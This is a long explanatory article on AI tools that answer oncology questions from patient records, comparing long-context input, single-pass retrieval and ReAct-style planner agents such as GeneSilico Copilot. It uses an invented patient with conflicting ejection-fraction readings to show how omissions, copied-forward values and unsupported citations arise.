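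The test would need to cover two kinds of outdated entry. A superseded result was correct when written, like the invented patient's 60% before treatment, and a model can usually handle it by choosing the most recent measurement. A copied-forward result may already have been out of date when someone pasted it into a new note, like the 60% recorded after her decline. Choosing the latest note then gives the wrong answer, and the model has to find the scan the figure came from.

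Relevance to the question does not resolve such conflicts. *MedBeads* points out that a retracted diagnosis can still closely match a query. Conversely, a laboratory result may share few words with the drug whose safety it affects, so the model may give little attention to the entry that matters most.

Removing duplicates helps only if the method keeps the right copy. In *Zero-Shot Large Language Models for Long Clinical Text Summarization with Temporal Reasoning*, Kruse, Hu and colleagues (2025) handled copied text in intensive-care records by keeping only the latest of several identical entries within a short period. This works for a repeated blood test, but applying a similar rule to the invented patient's whole record would delete the original 60% and keep the later copy. The outdated value would then appear only after the 40%, as though her heart had recovered.

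Kruse and colleagues found that models with longer context windows took in more of the record but did not consistently reason better about it, and still had difficulty following changes over time. They tested small open models on inputs averaging under 7,000 tokens, so these difficulties can arise well before a record becomes very long.

Other methods shorten the record without deciding which entries are current. One method in *The Verbose Context Problem in Medical Records* (2026) lists the medical codes at the start of the prompt and gives each a short identifier, so the prompt doesn't have to repeat the full descriptions. This saves tokens but would leave conflicts between entries unresolved.

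### Scores for current models

AI companies test their models on much longer inputs than most of these studies used, but mostly with synthetic text. In a common test, Needle in a Haystack, the model has to find a known sentence hidden in a long, unrelated document. Chroma, which makes a search database, points out that this mainly tests whether a model can match words.

MRCR is a harder test because the context contains several similar items. The model might have to reproduce the second of several poems about tapirs from a long conversation, to take an example from LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported results for the version with eight similar items:

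| Input length | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100% |
| 512,000 to one million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

GPT-6 Astra can evidently tell similar passages apart in inputs longer than most patient records. It does much better than the small models in Liu's experiment, but the task leaves out the hardest part of the clinical problem. The question specifies which poem to return, and a second poem does not make the first one out of date. An oncologist who asks about treatment does not mention that the record has two ejection fractions, so the model has to detect the conflict and determine which value is current. The scores are also for an earlier model than the one in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

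The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has no dedicated long-context test. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, the website Agentpedia quotes GraphWalks results from Anthropic's system card. GraphWalks asks a model to follow links through a network written out as text. When the task required following links over several steps, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 with inputs of 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with one million. On the simpler task of finding which items link directly to a given one, it scored 97.5 at one million tokens. These results fit Du and colleagues' view that long inputs harm reasoning even when a model can find individual facts. But the longer inputs probably also contained larger networks, which could explain part of the drop.

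The most relevant test of current models uses medical cases. Wisedocs, a company that processes medical documents for insurance claims, built ten synthetic cases of 25,000 to 64,000 tokens, each with 50 to 150 summaries of medical visits. Wisedocs' *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work* describes questions that require a model to combine information from the whole case, such as why a patient has not been able to return to work. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, puts 60 private questions to each model three times. Three other language models grade every answer for accuracy, meaning that nothing in it is wrong, and for completeness, meaning that it includes the necessary evidence and reasoning. The highest scores in Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* are:

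| Measure | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-6.2 Sol | 98.9% |
| Completeness | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.8% |
| Accurate and complete | Claude Fable 5.2 | 43.9% |

The best current models rarely make false statements on these cases, but they often omit something important. An answer that gave the invented patient's ejection fraction as 60% might pass the accuracy check, because that figure is in her record, but it should fail the completeness check because it omits the 40% reading.

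The percentages depend heavily on the grading. Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* reports that the Claude and GPT judges at first agreed on accuracy in 12.9% of a sample of answers. With clearer instructions, they still agreed in only 62.3%. Scores from different dates may also not be comparable. The top combined score in August 2026 was 64.4%, for the older Claude Fable 5, so the later fall to 43.9% probably reflects a change in the test or its grading.

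Wisedocs also tested the effect of irrelevant text by inserting completed medical and insurance forms between the pages of each case. Accuracy fell only slightly, with the largest drops in smaller models without extended reasoning. The shortest cases had the lowest accuracy. The small overall drop agrees with Liu's finding that unrelated text does little harm. Wisedocs plans to add misleading filler in a future version. All ten cases are shorter than the median emergency chart of 2022, and because they consist of summaries, they probably contain much less copied text than real notes.

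## Single-pass retrieval, its gains and its omissions

A search program can reduce a long record to a few passages before a model reads it, which removes much of the irrelevant text and some of the duplication. In single-pass retrieval, the program searches once, then the model answers once. If the search misses an important note, no later step looks for it.

### From question to cited answer

Suppose the invented patient's oncologist types "HER2 treatment options" into a tool that searches her record, treatment guidelines and drug labels.

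The tool has already split every document into chunks, because a whole note usually covers too many subjects to match one question well. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs*, Myers, Dligach and colleagues (2025) used overlapping chunks of 128 tokens. At that size, the median emergency chart would become about 770 chunks, even without overlap. Splitting can separate facts that belong together. One chunk might contain "ejection fraction 40%" and the next "trastuzumab stopped", with the date in neither.

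Keyword search ranks chunks by the words they share with the query. The usual formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words and less credit for each repetition. With common settings and a chunk of average length, each query word adds

ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)) × 2.2*f* / (*f* + 1.2)

*N* is the number of chunks, *n* is the number that contain the word, and *f* is how often the word appears in this chunk. Suppose "HER2" appears in 80 of the patient's 770 chunks, "treatment" in 300 and "options" in 10. A single mention is then worth 2.3 points for "HER2", 0.9 for "treatment" and 4.3 for "options". A social worker's note about housing options would outrank a chunk that mentions HER2 and treatment once each. The cardiac note, "Ejection fraction 40%, Herceptin held", contains none of the three words, so it scores zero.

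Embedding search can match passages that share no words with the query. A second model turns the query and each chunk into vectors, which are lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The program then ranks chunks by the cosine of the angle between their vector **a** and the query's vector **b**:

similarity = **a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|)

A simplified example uses vectors with only two dimensions, one for cancer treatment and one for heart function. If the query is (0.9, 0.1), a tumour board's note at (0.8, 0.2) has a similarity of 0.99 and the cardiac note at (0.2, 0.9) has 0.32. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions or more, without such clear meanings. The model may place Herceptin close to HER2, which would raise the cardiac note's similarity, but many chunks about her tumour would probably still be closer to the query.

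Some tools combine the two rankings. One method scores each chunk by adding 1/(60 + rank) from each list, so a chunk ranked third and fifth (0.031) scores higher than one ranked first and 200th (0.020). A reranker, a slower model that reads the query and a chunk together, may then reorder the best candidates. The reranker can't recover a chunk that both searches ranked too low to become a candidate.

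Roberts and colleagues point out that much of the recent progress in retrieval has come from additions such as rerankers, while the core search has improved little. Embedding search often needs adjustments, such as blending its scores with another method's, to be as robust as BM25. A basic system from the 1960s won the first round of TREC-COVID, a search competition held in 2020. Newer methods were clearly better by the third round, when teams had data to tune their systems.

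Finally, the tool puts the top chunks into the prompt with the question and tells the model to cite its sources. The model recommends T-DXd with pertuzumab, citing the pathology report for the patient's HER2 status and the FDA's announcement for the approval. The sources support both claims, so the answer gets a perfect score for faithfulness, even though it omits the heart problem that should delay the decision. A search for "ejection fraction" would probably have found both the 40% and the 60%, but the person writing the query would have needed to know that the heart matters for this choice.

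### How misses add up

Retrieval recall is the share of relevant passages or facts that a search returns. The oncologist's question needs at least four facts: the HER2 status of the returned cancer, the fall to 40%, the reason for stopping trastuzumab, and the heart limits on the T-DXd label. If the search finds each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all four arrive is

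0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

To find all four 95% of the time, the search would need a probability of 98.7% for each.

Misses are probably not independent, because facts in the same chunk are retrieved or missed together. If each fact has a 90% chance of being retrieved, the chance of finding all four could be as low as 60%, if no two are ever missed together, or as high as 90%, if all four are always missed together.

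Measured recall can be far below 0.9. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) took 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and listed 1,924 facts that good answers needed, nearly ten per question. Medical experts judged the top 16 passages that a common type of medical RAG system returned for each question. They found that 21.8% of the passages were relevant, and that together the passages contained 40.7% of the necessary facts. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant.

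Recall also depends on whether researchers count notes or facts. If three notes record the fall to 40% and the search returns one of them, it has found a third of the relevant notes but all of the relevant facts. Roberts and colleagues consider the count of facts more medically informative.

Recall on large collections is an estimate, because experts can't read every passage and usually judge only the top results from several search systems. A relevant passage that none of those systems ranked highly is not counted, so true recall may be lower than the published figure.

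### What retrieval gains

Some of the best results come from questions about published facts in a well-maintained database. In *A context-augmented large language model for accurate precision oncology medicine recommendations* (2026), Jun, Tanaka and colleagues connected a language model to the Molecular Oncology Almanac, which matches tumour mutations and other biomarkers to cancer drugs. Their system reached up to 95% accuracy on synthetic questions and 93% on questions from practising oncologists.

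The size of the gain is less certain. Dougherty's article *Dana-Farber Researchers Create Experimental AI-based Oncologist's Assistant*, from the cancer centre where Jun works, puts GPT-4o's accuracy without the database at 85.9% to 89.3%. That leaves a gain of at most about nine percentage points. The study's preprint, *Implementing a context-augmented large language model to guide precision cancer medicine*, reported 54% to 69% for the model alone and 91% to 99% with the database. The two versions differ mostly in the baseline.

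The preprint also tested a database of unstructured text, which gave 73% to 85% accuracy. Structured entries raised precision, the share of recommendations that were correct, from 49.0% to 79.9%. How experts organise the source therefore matters a good deal, but most of a patient's notes have no such structure. Even with retrieval, the model sometimes invented a drug when no approved one existed for a patient, until Jun reduced a setting that Dougherty describes as the model's creativity.

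Two other studies favour retrieval. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) had models write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses, and retrieval consistently beat answering from memory. In *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models in Guideline-Concordant Prostate-Specific Antigen Testing*, a RAG tool followed guidelines in more than 95% of scenarios, compared with 60% to 75% for junior clinicians. That comparison is with doctors, so it doesn't show how much retrieval added to the model. In one of the tool's errors, the search returned the necessary guideline passages, but the model still called a normal blood test result "moderately elevated" and recommended an unnecessary repeat.

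The meta-analysis *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* pooled results from 15 studies. Augmented systems ranked the correct diagnosis first in 52.5% of cases, compared with 35.4% for models working alone. But the augmented group included agents and models with extra training as well as retrieval systems, so the 17-point difference cannot be attributed to retrieval alone. Results varied widely between studies, and 99.6% of that variation was due to differences between the studies rather than chance.

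For patient records, Myers and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They used real hospital stays of at least seven days, 200 for each of three tasks, with average lengths of 74,000 to 108,000 tokens. The models had to list the scans a patient received, reconstruct the antibiotics given for an infection, and identify the main diagnoses. Each model received 20, 40 or 60 retrieved chunks, a similar amount of the most recent notes, or up to 128,000 tokens of notes. The results for o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, were as follows:

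| Task and measure | 60 retrieved chunks | Latest 8,000 tokens | Up to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans (F1) | 73.5 | 22.2 | 77.0 |
| Antibiotic names (F1) | 80.1 | 67.1 | 77.5 |
| Antibiotic dates (overlap) | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Main diagnoses (F1) | 39.8 | 41.4 | 41.3 |

F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. Overlap measures how well the model's dates match the specialist's, where 1 is a perfect match. Sixty chunks come to less than 8,000 tokens, so retrieval nearly matched the long input using roughly a tenth of the text. Retrieval did much better than recent notes on the scan task, which is unsurprising because scans take place throughout a stay and the latest notes cover only the end of it.

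The wording of the queries may also have helped. Myers and colleagues wrote one query for each task, and the one for scans listed the types of scan. The query for diagnoses was "What are the patient's diagnoses?", and on that task retrieval did slightly worse than using the latest notes. "HER2 treatment options" is closer to the diagnosis query, since it doesn't name the evidence needed for the answer. Myers and colleagues suspect, however, that the scoring or the task itself lowered all the results for diagnoses.

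Giving o4-mini more text barely reduced its omissions. It found 64.8% of the scans with 60 chunks and 66.6% with up to 128,000 tokens, so retrieval can't be the main reason it missed a third of them. Some scans may not appear in the notes, because the reference list came from the hospital's procedure records. On the antibiotic task, where the researchers examined the causes of errors, 20 chunks left out useful information for 32% of the drugs. For 22.4% of the drugs, even the full notes didn't contain everything needed, often because treatment had begun at another hospital.

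### Splitting the retrieved text

Even when the search returns the right passage, the model may overlook it among the others. BriefContext, a method from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A MapReduce Approach to Effectively Utilize Long Context Information*, tries to prevent this by giving the model several short inputs in place of one long one. It works in four steps:

1. Search for documents that match the question.
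2. Rank them by both BM25 and embeddings. If the two rankings overlap enough, assume the key document is near the top and answer in the usual way.
3. Otherwise, divide the documents into groups and have the model extract the relevant information from each group separately.
4. Give the extracts to the model and have it combine them into one answer.

In a controlled test on 105 medical research questions, researchers placed the key document at five different positions among those retrieved. With 16 documents, BriefContext raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy from 52.0% to 58.9% and Mixtral's from 56.4% to 60.0%. With real search rankings, it raised the scores of all four models tested by 1.7 to 10.7 percentage points. The ordinary RAG scores in the second test came from an earlier benchmark, so differences in setup may explain part of the gain.

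Three medical experts also compared answers to 48 open questions. They rated BriefContext's answer better for 14, worse for 6 and equal for 28, which is too small a difference to rule out chance.

When the groups of documents led to different answers, the final step chose correctly in 74.7% of cases. The invented patient's record would pose the same problem if the 40% and the 60% fell into different groups. The model would have to choose between two short extracts, perhaps without the details that identify the 60% as a copy. BriefContext also can't recover a note that the search missed. All the models in the test are old, and position effects in short inputs have since become much smaller, so a current model would probably gain less.

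### When retrieval makes answers worse

Basu's experiment with patient records showed that retrieving the right sentence does not ensure a right answer. Kim and colleagues found that retrieval can also make a model's answers worse. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgements about the retrieved passages, the citations and 800 responses from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. They rated 68.0% of GPT-4o's responses as factual without retrieval and 62.0% with it, or 12 fewer out of 200. Llama's share fell by one percentage point, and both models' responses also became less complete.

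Irrelevant passages were one likely cause. Llama's statements were factual 94.0% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.3% when they cited an irrelevant one. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and Llama used them in its answer. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen based on a cited study that used that dose but did not address safety.

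Retrieval also led models to omit facts they would otherwise have mentioned. When the search found no support for a necessary fact, Llama included it 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% for the same facts without retrieval. GPT-4o's rate fell less, from 58.1% without retrieval to 56.4% with it. A model with poor search results may therefore omit a warning it would have given from memory.

The 2026 revision of the paper adds newer models, and retrieval did not help the strongest ones. Ordinary retrieval reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on medical question sets and by 5.0 points on difficult cases from *JAMA*. Kim and colleagues then had the model write out its initial reasoning to produce a better search query, and used a filter trained on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. With both changes, Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.0 points higher on the *JAMA* cases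 than it did without retrieval, while GPT-5.4 still scored 1.0 point lower.

Better queries can still repeat a model's mistake. In one child's case, the model's initial reasoning pointed to parvovirus infection, so the queries targeted parvovirus and the search missed the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis.

These tests mostly cover established knowledge, which a strong model already has, so they don't show that retrieval is useless for facts a model can't have learned, such as the invented patient's ejection fraction or the latest revision of the T-DXd label.

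### Whether the sources support the claims

The citations meant to let a doctor check an answer often fail to support it. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions with SourceCheckup, a system that compares each statement with the sources cited for it. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses lacked full support from their cited sources. Doctors' independent assessments backed these results.

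Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported. If unsupported statements were scattered at random, only 17% of five-statement responses would be fully supported. Over half of the actual responses were fully supported, so the unsupported statements were probably concentrated in certain responses. A reader who checks one good citation in each response would miss many unsupported statements.

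A statement without support from its cited source may still be true, so these figures are not hallucination rates. However, even systems with retrieval generate some made-up citations. In Kim and colleagues' test, 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's did not come from the retrieved passages. The researchers checked a sample of those references and could not confirm the existence of 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's.

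*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article from October 2026, distinguishes between whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the decision. In the invented patient's case, the later note cited for the 60% exists and supports the figure, but it is inadequate for the decision.

### Omissions against hallucinations

Roberts and colleagues argue that omissions will limit clinical tools more than hallucinations will, because omissions are harder for a doctor to detect. If an answer gives a false ejection fraction with a link to a note, the doctor can open the note and see that it contains no such value. If the answer doesn't mention the heart, there is no link to follow. To be sure nothing is missing, the doctor would have to read the whole record, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

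They also expect hallucinations to decline faster, because research concentrates on language models while core search methods improve slowly. Doctors may not be prepared for the errors that remain. In an ongoing study, all eight clinicians interviewed so far raised hallucinations as a concern. None had seriously considered omissions until the interviewer mentioned them, but all eight then agreed they were a significant concern.

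Results from other studies fit this view. In Asgari and colleagues' test of note-writing, the published percentages imply about 286 major omissions, more than three times the number of major hallucinations. On Artificial Analysis's long medical cases, the best models' answers were nearly always accurate but often incomplete. Neither test involved retrieval, so they show that omissions are common but not that search causes them. Better search would not prevent a model from leaving out a fact already in its context.

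The argument also relies on doctors checking sources, and Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that few do. Wu and colleagues also found that the sources often don't support the claims. An unchecked hallucination is no safer than an omission, so the difference in safety is smaller in practice.

Some omissions are also easier to guard against than the argument suggests. A tool could automatically look up the latest heart scan whenever a doctor asks about a HER2-directed drug. This works only for facts someone has thought to list, and it could still return the copied 60%.

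Roberts and colleagues know of no large study that measures how much harm omissions cause, partly because omissions are hard to count. They argue convincingly that omissions are harder to detect, but the claim that omissions will matter more for patients is still a prediction.

One way to count omissions is to have experts list the facts a complete answer should contain, then check which ones are missing. *Evaluating Eight Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Large Language Models' Responses to Clinical Questions* (Krump, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) used a less laborious version to compare eight commercial tools, including OpenEvidence. ChatGPT collected the key concepts from all eight answers to each question, and the researchers divided them into "must-have" and "nice-to-have". This method can detect facts that one tool omits and another includes, but not facts that all eight omit.

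### What evaluations leave out

Most studies of medical RAG don't test the steps where these errors occur. Zhao, Miao and colleagues, in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 studies of healthcare systems with retrieval, found in searches up to May 14, 2026. They recorded what each study evaluated:

| What the study evaluated | Studies | Share |
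|---|---|---|
| The search results, separately from the answer | 47 | 29.9% |
| Whether answers were faithful to the evidence | 41 | 26.1% |
| Whether citations and sources were correct | 12 | 7.6% |
| How the system handled conflicting evidence | 9 | 5.7% |
| Use in a clinical workflow, prospective study or deployment | 17 | 10.8% |

Only 32 of the 157 studies reported retrieval recall. In the others, a reader can't tell whether a wrong or incomplete answer came from a failed search or from a model that misused good results. A search can also fail even when the answer is correct, because the model may have learned the answer in training.

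In a minority of the studies (21), the system searched material related to health records. Most of the others relied on public sources such as guidelines and journal articles. Two were prospective clinical studies. Only nine addressed conflicting evidence, which was the difficulty in the invented patient's record.

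## How a planner agent works

A single search for "HER2 treatment options" is likely to miss the note about the invented patient's heart. A planner agent can search again with a query based on the first results. For example, if a drug label mentions the heart, the agent can search the patient's record for her ejection fraction.

### Model, tools and harness

A planner agent consists of a language model, some tools and a program that connects them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness. The harness gives the model the question and a list of tools. When the model writes a request such as "search the record for ejection fraction", the harness runs the search, adds the results to the context and runs the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes an answer or reaches a step limit.

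The tools can do more than search text. The oncology agent in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* can search the web and PubMed, a database of medical articles, and call programs that interpret scans.

Planner agents differ from similar systems in how the next step is decided:

| System | What decides the next step | With the invented patient |
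|---|---|---|
| Single-pass retrieval | Nothing, since there is one search and one answer | Searches once for "HER2 treatment options" |
| Fixed multi-step pipeline | Rules that developers wrote in advance | Always searches the record, then the guidelines, then the drug labels |
| Planner agent | The model, after reading each result | Searches for her ejection fraction because a drug label mentions it |
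| Group of conversing agents | Messages between several models | An "oncologist" model and a "cardiologist" model discuss her case |

A system can have many steps without being a planner agent. For example, BriefContext, which splits retrieved documents into groups, always follows rules set by its developers. A planner agent may use more than one language model, for instance to summarise search results, as long as a single model makes the decisions. The types of agent can overlap, because each agent in a group can have its own tools. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that many systems combine several of these designs.

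### Reason, act, observe

Many planner agents use a loop called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *ReAct*. The model writes a thought about what it needs, then an action such as a search. The harness returns the result, called an observation, and the model writes its next thought.

In Yao and colleagues' notation, the context *c*ₜ at step *t* contains all the actions and observations so far, and the model chooses its next action *a*ₜ with probability π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ). Without thoughts, the action must come from a set *A* of things the agent can do, such as its searches. ReAct enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is all possible text. A thought is an action from *L*. It retrieves nothing, but it becomes part of the context and so influences the next choice:

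*c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought)

Suppose the invented patient's oncologist asks which HER2-directed treatment suits her now, and the agent can search her record, treatment guidelines and drug labels. A successful run might look like this:

| Step | Reason | Act | Observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The options depend on her tumour and past treatment. | Search the record for HER2 status and previous drugs | The returned cancer is HER2-positive, and she has had trastuzumab. |
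| 2 | Recommendations may have changed. | Search the guidelines for initial treatment of HER2-positive cancer that has spread | T-DXd with pertuzumab is an option. |
| 3 | T-DXd may be unsafe for some patients. | Search the drug labels for T-DXd warnings | Doctors must measure the ejection fraction first. Nobody has studied patients who start below 50%. |
| 4 | Her ejection fraction is needed. | Search the record for "ejection fraction" | One note gives 40%, and a later one gives 60%. |
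| 5 | The two values conflict. | Search the record for the original heart scans | A scan before trastuzumab showed 60%, and one during treatment showed 40%. There is no later scan. |
| 6 | Most alternatives contain trastuzumab. | Search the drug labels for restarting trastuzumab after heart damage | Nobody has studied whether this is safe. |

The model can now explain the conflict between the two values and recommend a new heart scan.

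The oncologist did not have to type "ejection fraction", because the label found in step 3 supplied the term. But the loop does not guarantee this outcome. If the model had searched the label only for the dose, it might never have looked for the patient's ejection fraction. At step 4 it could also have accepted the 60% figure because that note is more recent, and answered without looking for the scans.

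The loop also builds up a long context. If the first prompt has 1,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the final input has 13,000 tokens, with the conflicting ejection fractions from step 4 just past the middle. Current models can usually use information anywhere in an input of that length, but a longer search would produce a longer context.

Because the harness sends the whole context each time, the seven inputs total 49,000 tokens. At the listed price of Claude Fable 5.1, they cost about 49 cents before any discount for repeated text. That is about half the cost of sending the median emergency chart.

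Real runs can be less orderly. *LAMMI-Pathology* (2026) includes one in which an agent tried to look up the gene for HER2. The first tool returned an error. The model gave the second tool a gene identifier, apparently from memory, and got the entry for an unrelated gene. It then noted that the other tools had failed or returned incorrect data and tried a third, whose first result was another wrong gene. The loop gave the model a chance to notice the wrong result and try again, but after three calls it still didn't have the entry it wanted.

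### The original evidence for ReAct

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on general knowledge, using Google's PaLM-540B. The model saw a few worked examples and could search Wikipedia, look for a word within a page, or finish with an answer. HotpotQA questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. In FEVER, the model decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or contains too little information. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

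| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without search | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Search without written thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Majority vote of 21 answers without search | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct, with the vote as a fallback | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| The vote, with ReAct as a fallback | 34.2 | 64.6 |

Yao and colleagues' reading of the HotpotQA answers is better evidence than these scores that ReAct reduces hallucination. They examined 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from each method. Hallucination accounted for 56% of the failures without search and none of ReAct's, though with only 50 ReAct failures sampled, the true share could be as high as about 6%.

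Other errors replaced the hallucinations. Reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% without search. Often the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. Although ReAct hallucinated less, its total score on HotpotQA was slightly lower than the score for reasoning alone.

It is also unclear how much the written thoughts contribute. They raised scores by about two points over search alone on both tests. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examined planning tasks, including a text game about household chores, and concluded that ReAct's performance came from the close similarity between the worked examples and the task, rather than from alternating thoughts with actions. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms,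 affected the results. This criticism applies less directly to newer models with built-in support for tool calls, which depend less on such examples.

### GeneSilico Copilot

Das, Maheswari and colleagues (2024), in *Improved precision oncology question-answering using agentic LLM*, presented a planner agent as a way to mitigate hallucination, incoherence and lost-in-the-middle errors together. Their system, GeneSilico Copilot, is a ReAct agent for breast cancer. They tested it with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models at the time. Its tools cover four kinds of information:

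- Guidelines from three cancer organisations: the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) and the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO).
- Drug data, including doses, side effects and how each drug works, from FDA labels and other references.
- More than 900 clinical trials, with their eligibility criteria, status and locations.
- Medical literature, mainly from PubMed.

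None of these tools searches a patient's record. The oncologist has to describe the case in the question, so someone must first find the relevant facts or paste in the notes. For the invented patient, the Copilot could look up the heart limits for T-DXd but could not search her record for the original scans. If the oncologist pasted in the whole record, the 40% would still be in the middle of a long input.

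Das and colleagues give two reasons for keeping each source in a separate store with its own search tool. Guidelines from different organisations use similar language, so one combined search tends to mix them up. The sources also differ greatly in size. The NCCN guidelines have 17,100 tokens, the PubMed material has 460,000 and the trial documents have 3.4 million. In a store combining all three, the guidelines would make up only 0.4% of the text, and five equal-sized chunks chosen at random would include NCCN text only about 2% of the time. Real searches favour relevant text, but a question about HER2 treatment would also match many trial documents about HER2 drugs.

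Separate stores prevent the trials from crowding out the guidelines, but the model must now choose the right store. If it never calls the drug tool, the label's heart limits won't be in its context. The NCCN guidelines, at 17,100 tokens, would have fitted in full into GPT-4 Turbo's context window. Including them all would have been simpler and would have removed the risk of a search missing a recommendation.

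Each tool runs a weighted-term search and an embedding search, then merges the rankings. A language model then turns the retrieved documents into a short observation for the agent. The documents carry metadata, including web addresses where available, so the Copilot can cite its sources at each step and in the final answer. The user also sees the agent's thoughts and observations, which makes it easier to check what the agent looked up.

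Das and colleagues illustrate the process with a HER2-positive case. The agent sends the query "HER2+ breast cancer treatment" to both the NCCN and ASCO tools, then looks up the drugs T-DXd and taselisib. The NCCN tool returns regimens such as paclitaxel with a year of trastuzumab, a treatment for early-stage disease. The ASCO tool returns first, second and later treatments for advanced disease. The query didn't specify the stage, so the model had to work out which result applied. The ASCO result also lists trastuzumab, pertuzumab and a taxane as the first treatment, but the FDA approved T-DXd with pertuzumab for that use in December 2025, which shows why the stores need regular updates.

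### Two versions with the same results

Das and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on September 24, 2024, and a second on October 5. The description of the system changed considerably in those eleven days:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored documents | Split into chunks, with linked summaries | Kept whole, with summaries |
| Text used for the search | Chunks and summaries | Summaries only |
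| Model that wrote the summaries | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| Invented patient cases | Three | Four |
| Multiple-choice accuracy, GPT-4 agent | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Faithfulness on in-house questions, Claude agent | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Version 1 split documents so that a search could return only the relevant part, with a summary to supply the missing context. Version 2 keeps documents whole, since newer models can read them in full. The search finds a document through its summary, then a language model extracts the part that answers the query. Keeping documents whole keeps related facts together, but a fact that the summary omits can be hard to find. If the summary of a drug label left out the limits on heart function, a search for "ejection fraction" might miss the label even though the full text contains the answer.

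Version 2 also describes a second set of instructions for the model to reason like a tumour board, a meeting of cancer specialists. The agent now has a working memory for its searches. When this memory outgrows the context window, a language model compresses the middle and leaves the original question and the current step intact. This compression could remove the kind of fact that models already tend to overlook. For the invented patient, the compressed text might keep one ejection fraction and drop the other, or lose the detail that shows which is current.

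Despite these changes, every score in the text of version 2 is the same as in version 1. A redesigned system would be unlikely to produce identical results on every measure, so Das and colleagues may have kept the old scores, or version 1 may have described the tested system inaccurately. A note with version 2 mentions only a more detailed methodology section and an updated supplementary section, and a reader can't tell which design produced the results. The evaluation also didn't test the tumour-board instructions, because Das and colleagues replaced them to get answers in the required format.

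### How the Copilot scored

The largest test used 223 multiple-choice questions about breast cancer from two public collections of medical exam questions. The GPT-4 agent had the highest accuracy, 0.83 (about 185 correct answers), and did better than both GPT-4 alone and GPT-4 with basic RAG. With this many questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

The agent also scored 0.83 for precision, recall and F1. Precision is how often a given answer was correct when the system chose it, recall is how often the system chose that answer when it was correct, and F1 combines the two. These measures add little here, because average recall equals accuracy when each answer is weighted by how often it is correct. Recall here also does not measure how many relevant passages the searches found.

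For open questions, Das and colleagues used DeepEval, a program in which a language model grades the answers. It reports four scores from 0 to 1:

- Context precision measures whether the search ranks relevant passages above irrelevant ones.
- Context relevancy measures how much of the retrieved text is relevant to the question.
- Faithfulness measures how well the facts in the answer agree with the retrieved text.
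- Answer relevancy is the share of statements in the answer that address the question.

On 113 open questions, both agents scored 0.27 for context relevancy. The paper reports this as an improvement of up to 2,600% over basic RAG, which implies that basic RAG scored about 0.01. The agents' searches were much better by this measure, but most of what they returned was still irrelevant. Basic RAG is also a weak comparison, since almost all of its results were irrelevant. Faithfulness was similar across the systems, although the Claude agent had a perfect score.

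The team wrote the last 25 questions with practising oncologists, to resemble real cases involving cancer genetics:

| Measure | Claude, basic RAG | Claude agent | GPT-4, basic RAG | GPT-4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context precision | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Context relevancy | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The most direct evidence about hallucination is the faithfulness score on these questions, which was 0.98 for the Claude agent and 0.85 for Claude with basic RAG. With only 25 questions, a few answers could account for the difference. Basic RAG would score 0.85 if about four of its answers were unsupported and the rest fully supported. Das and colleagues call the scores comparable across models and report no statistical test.

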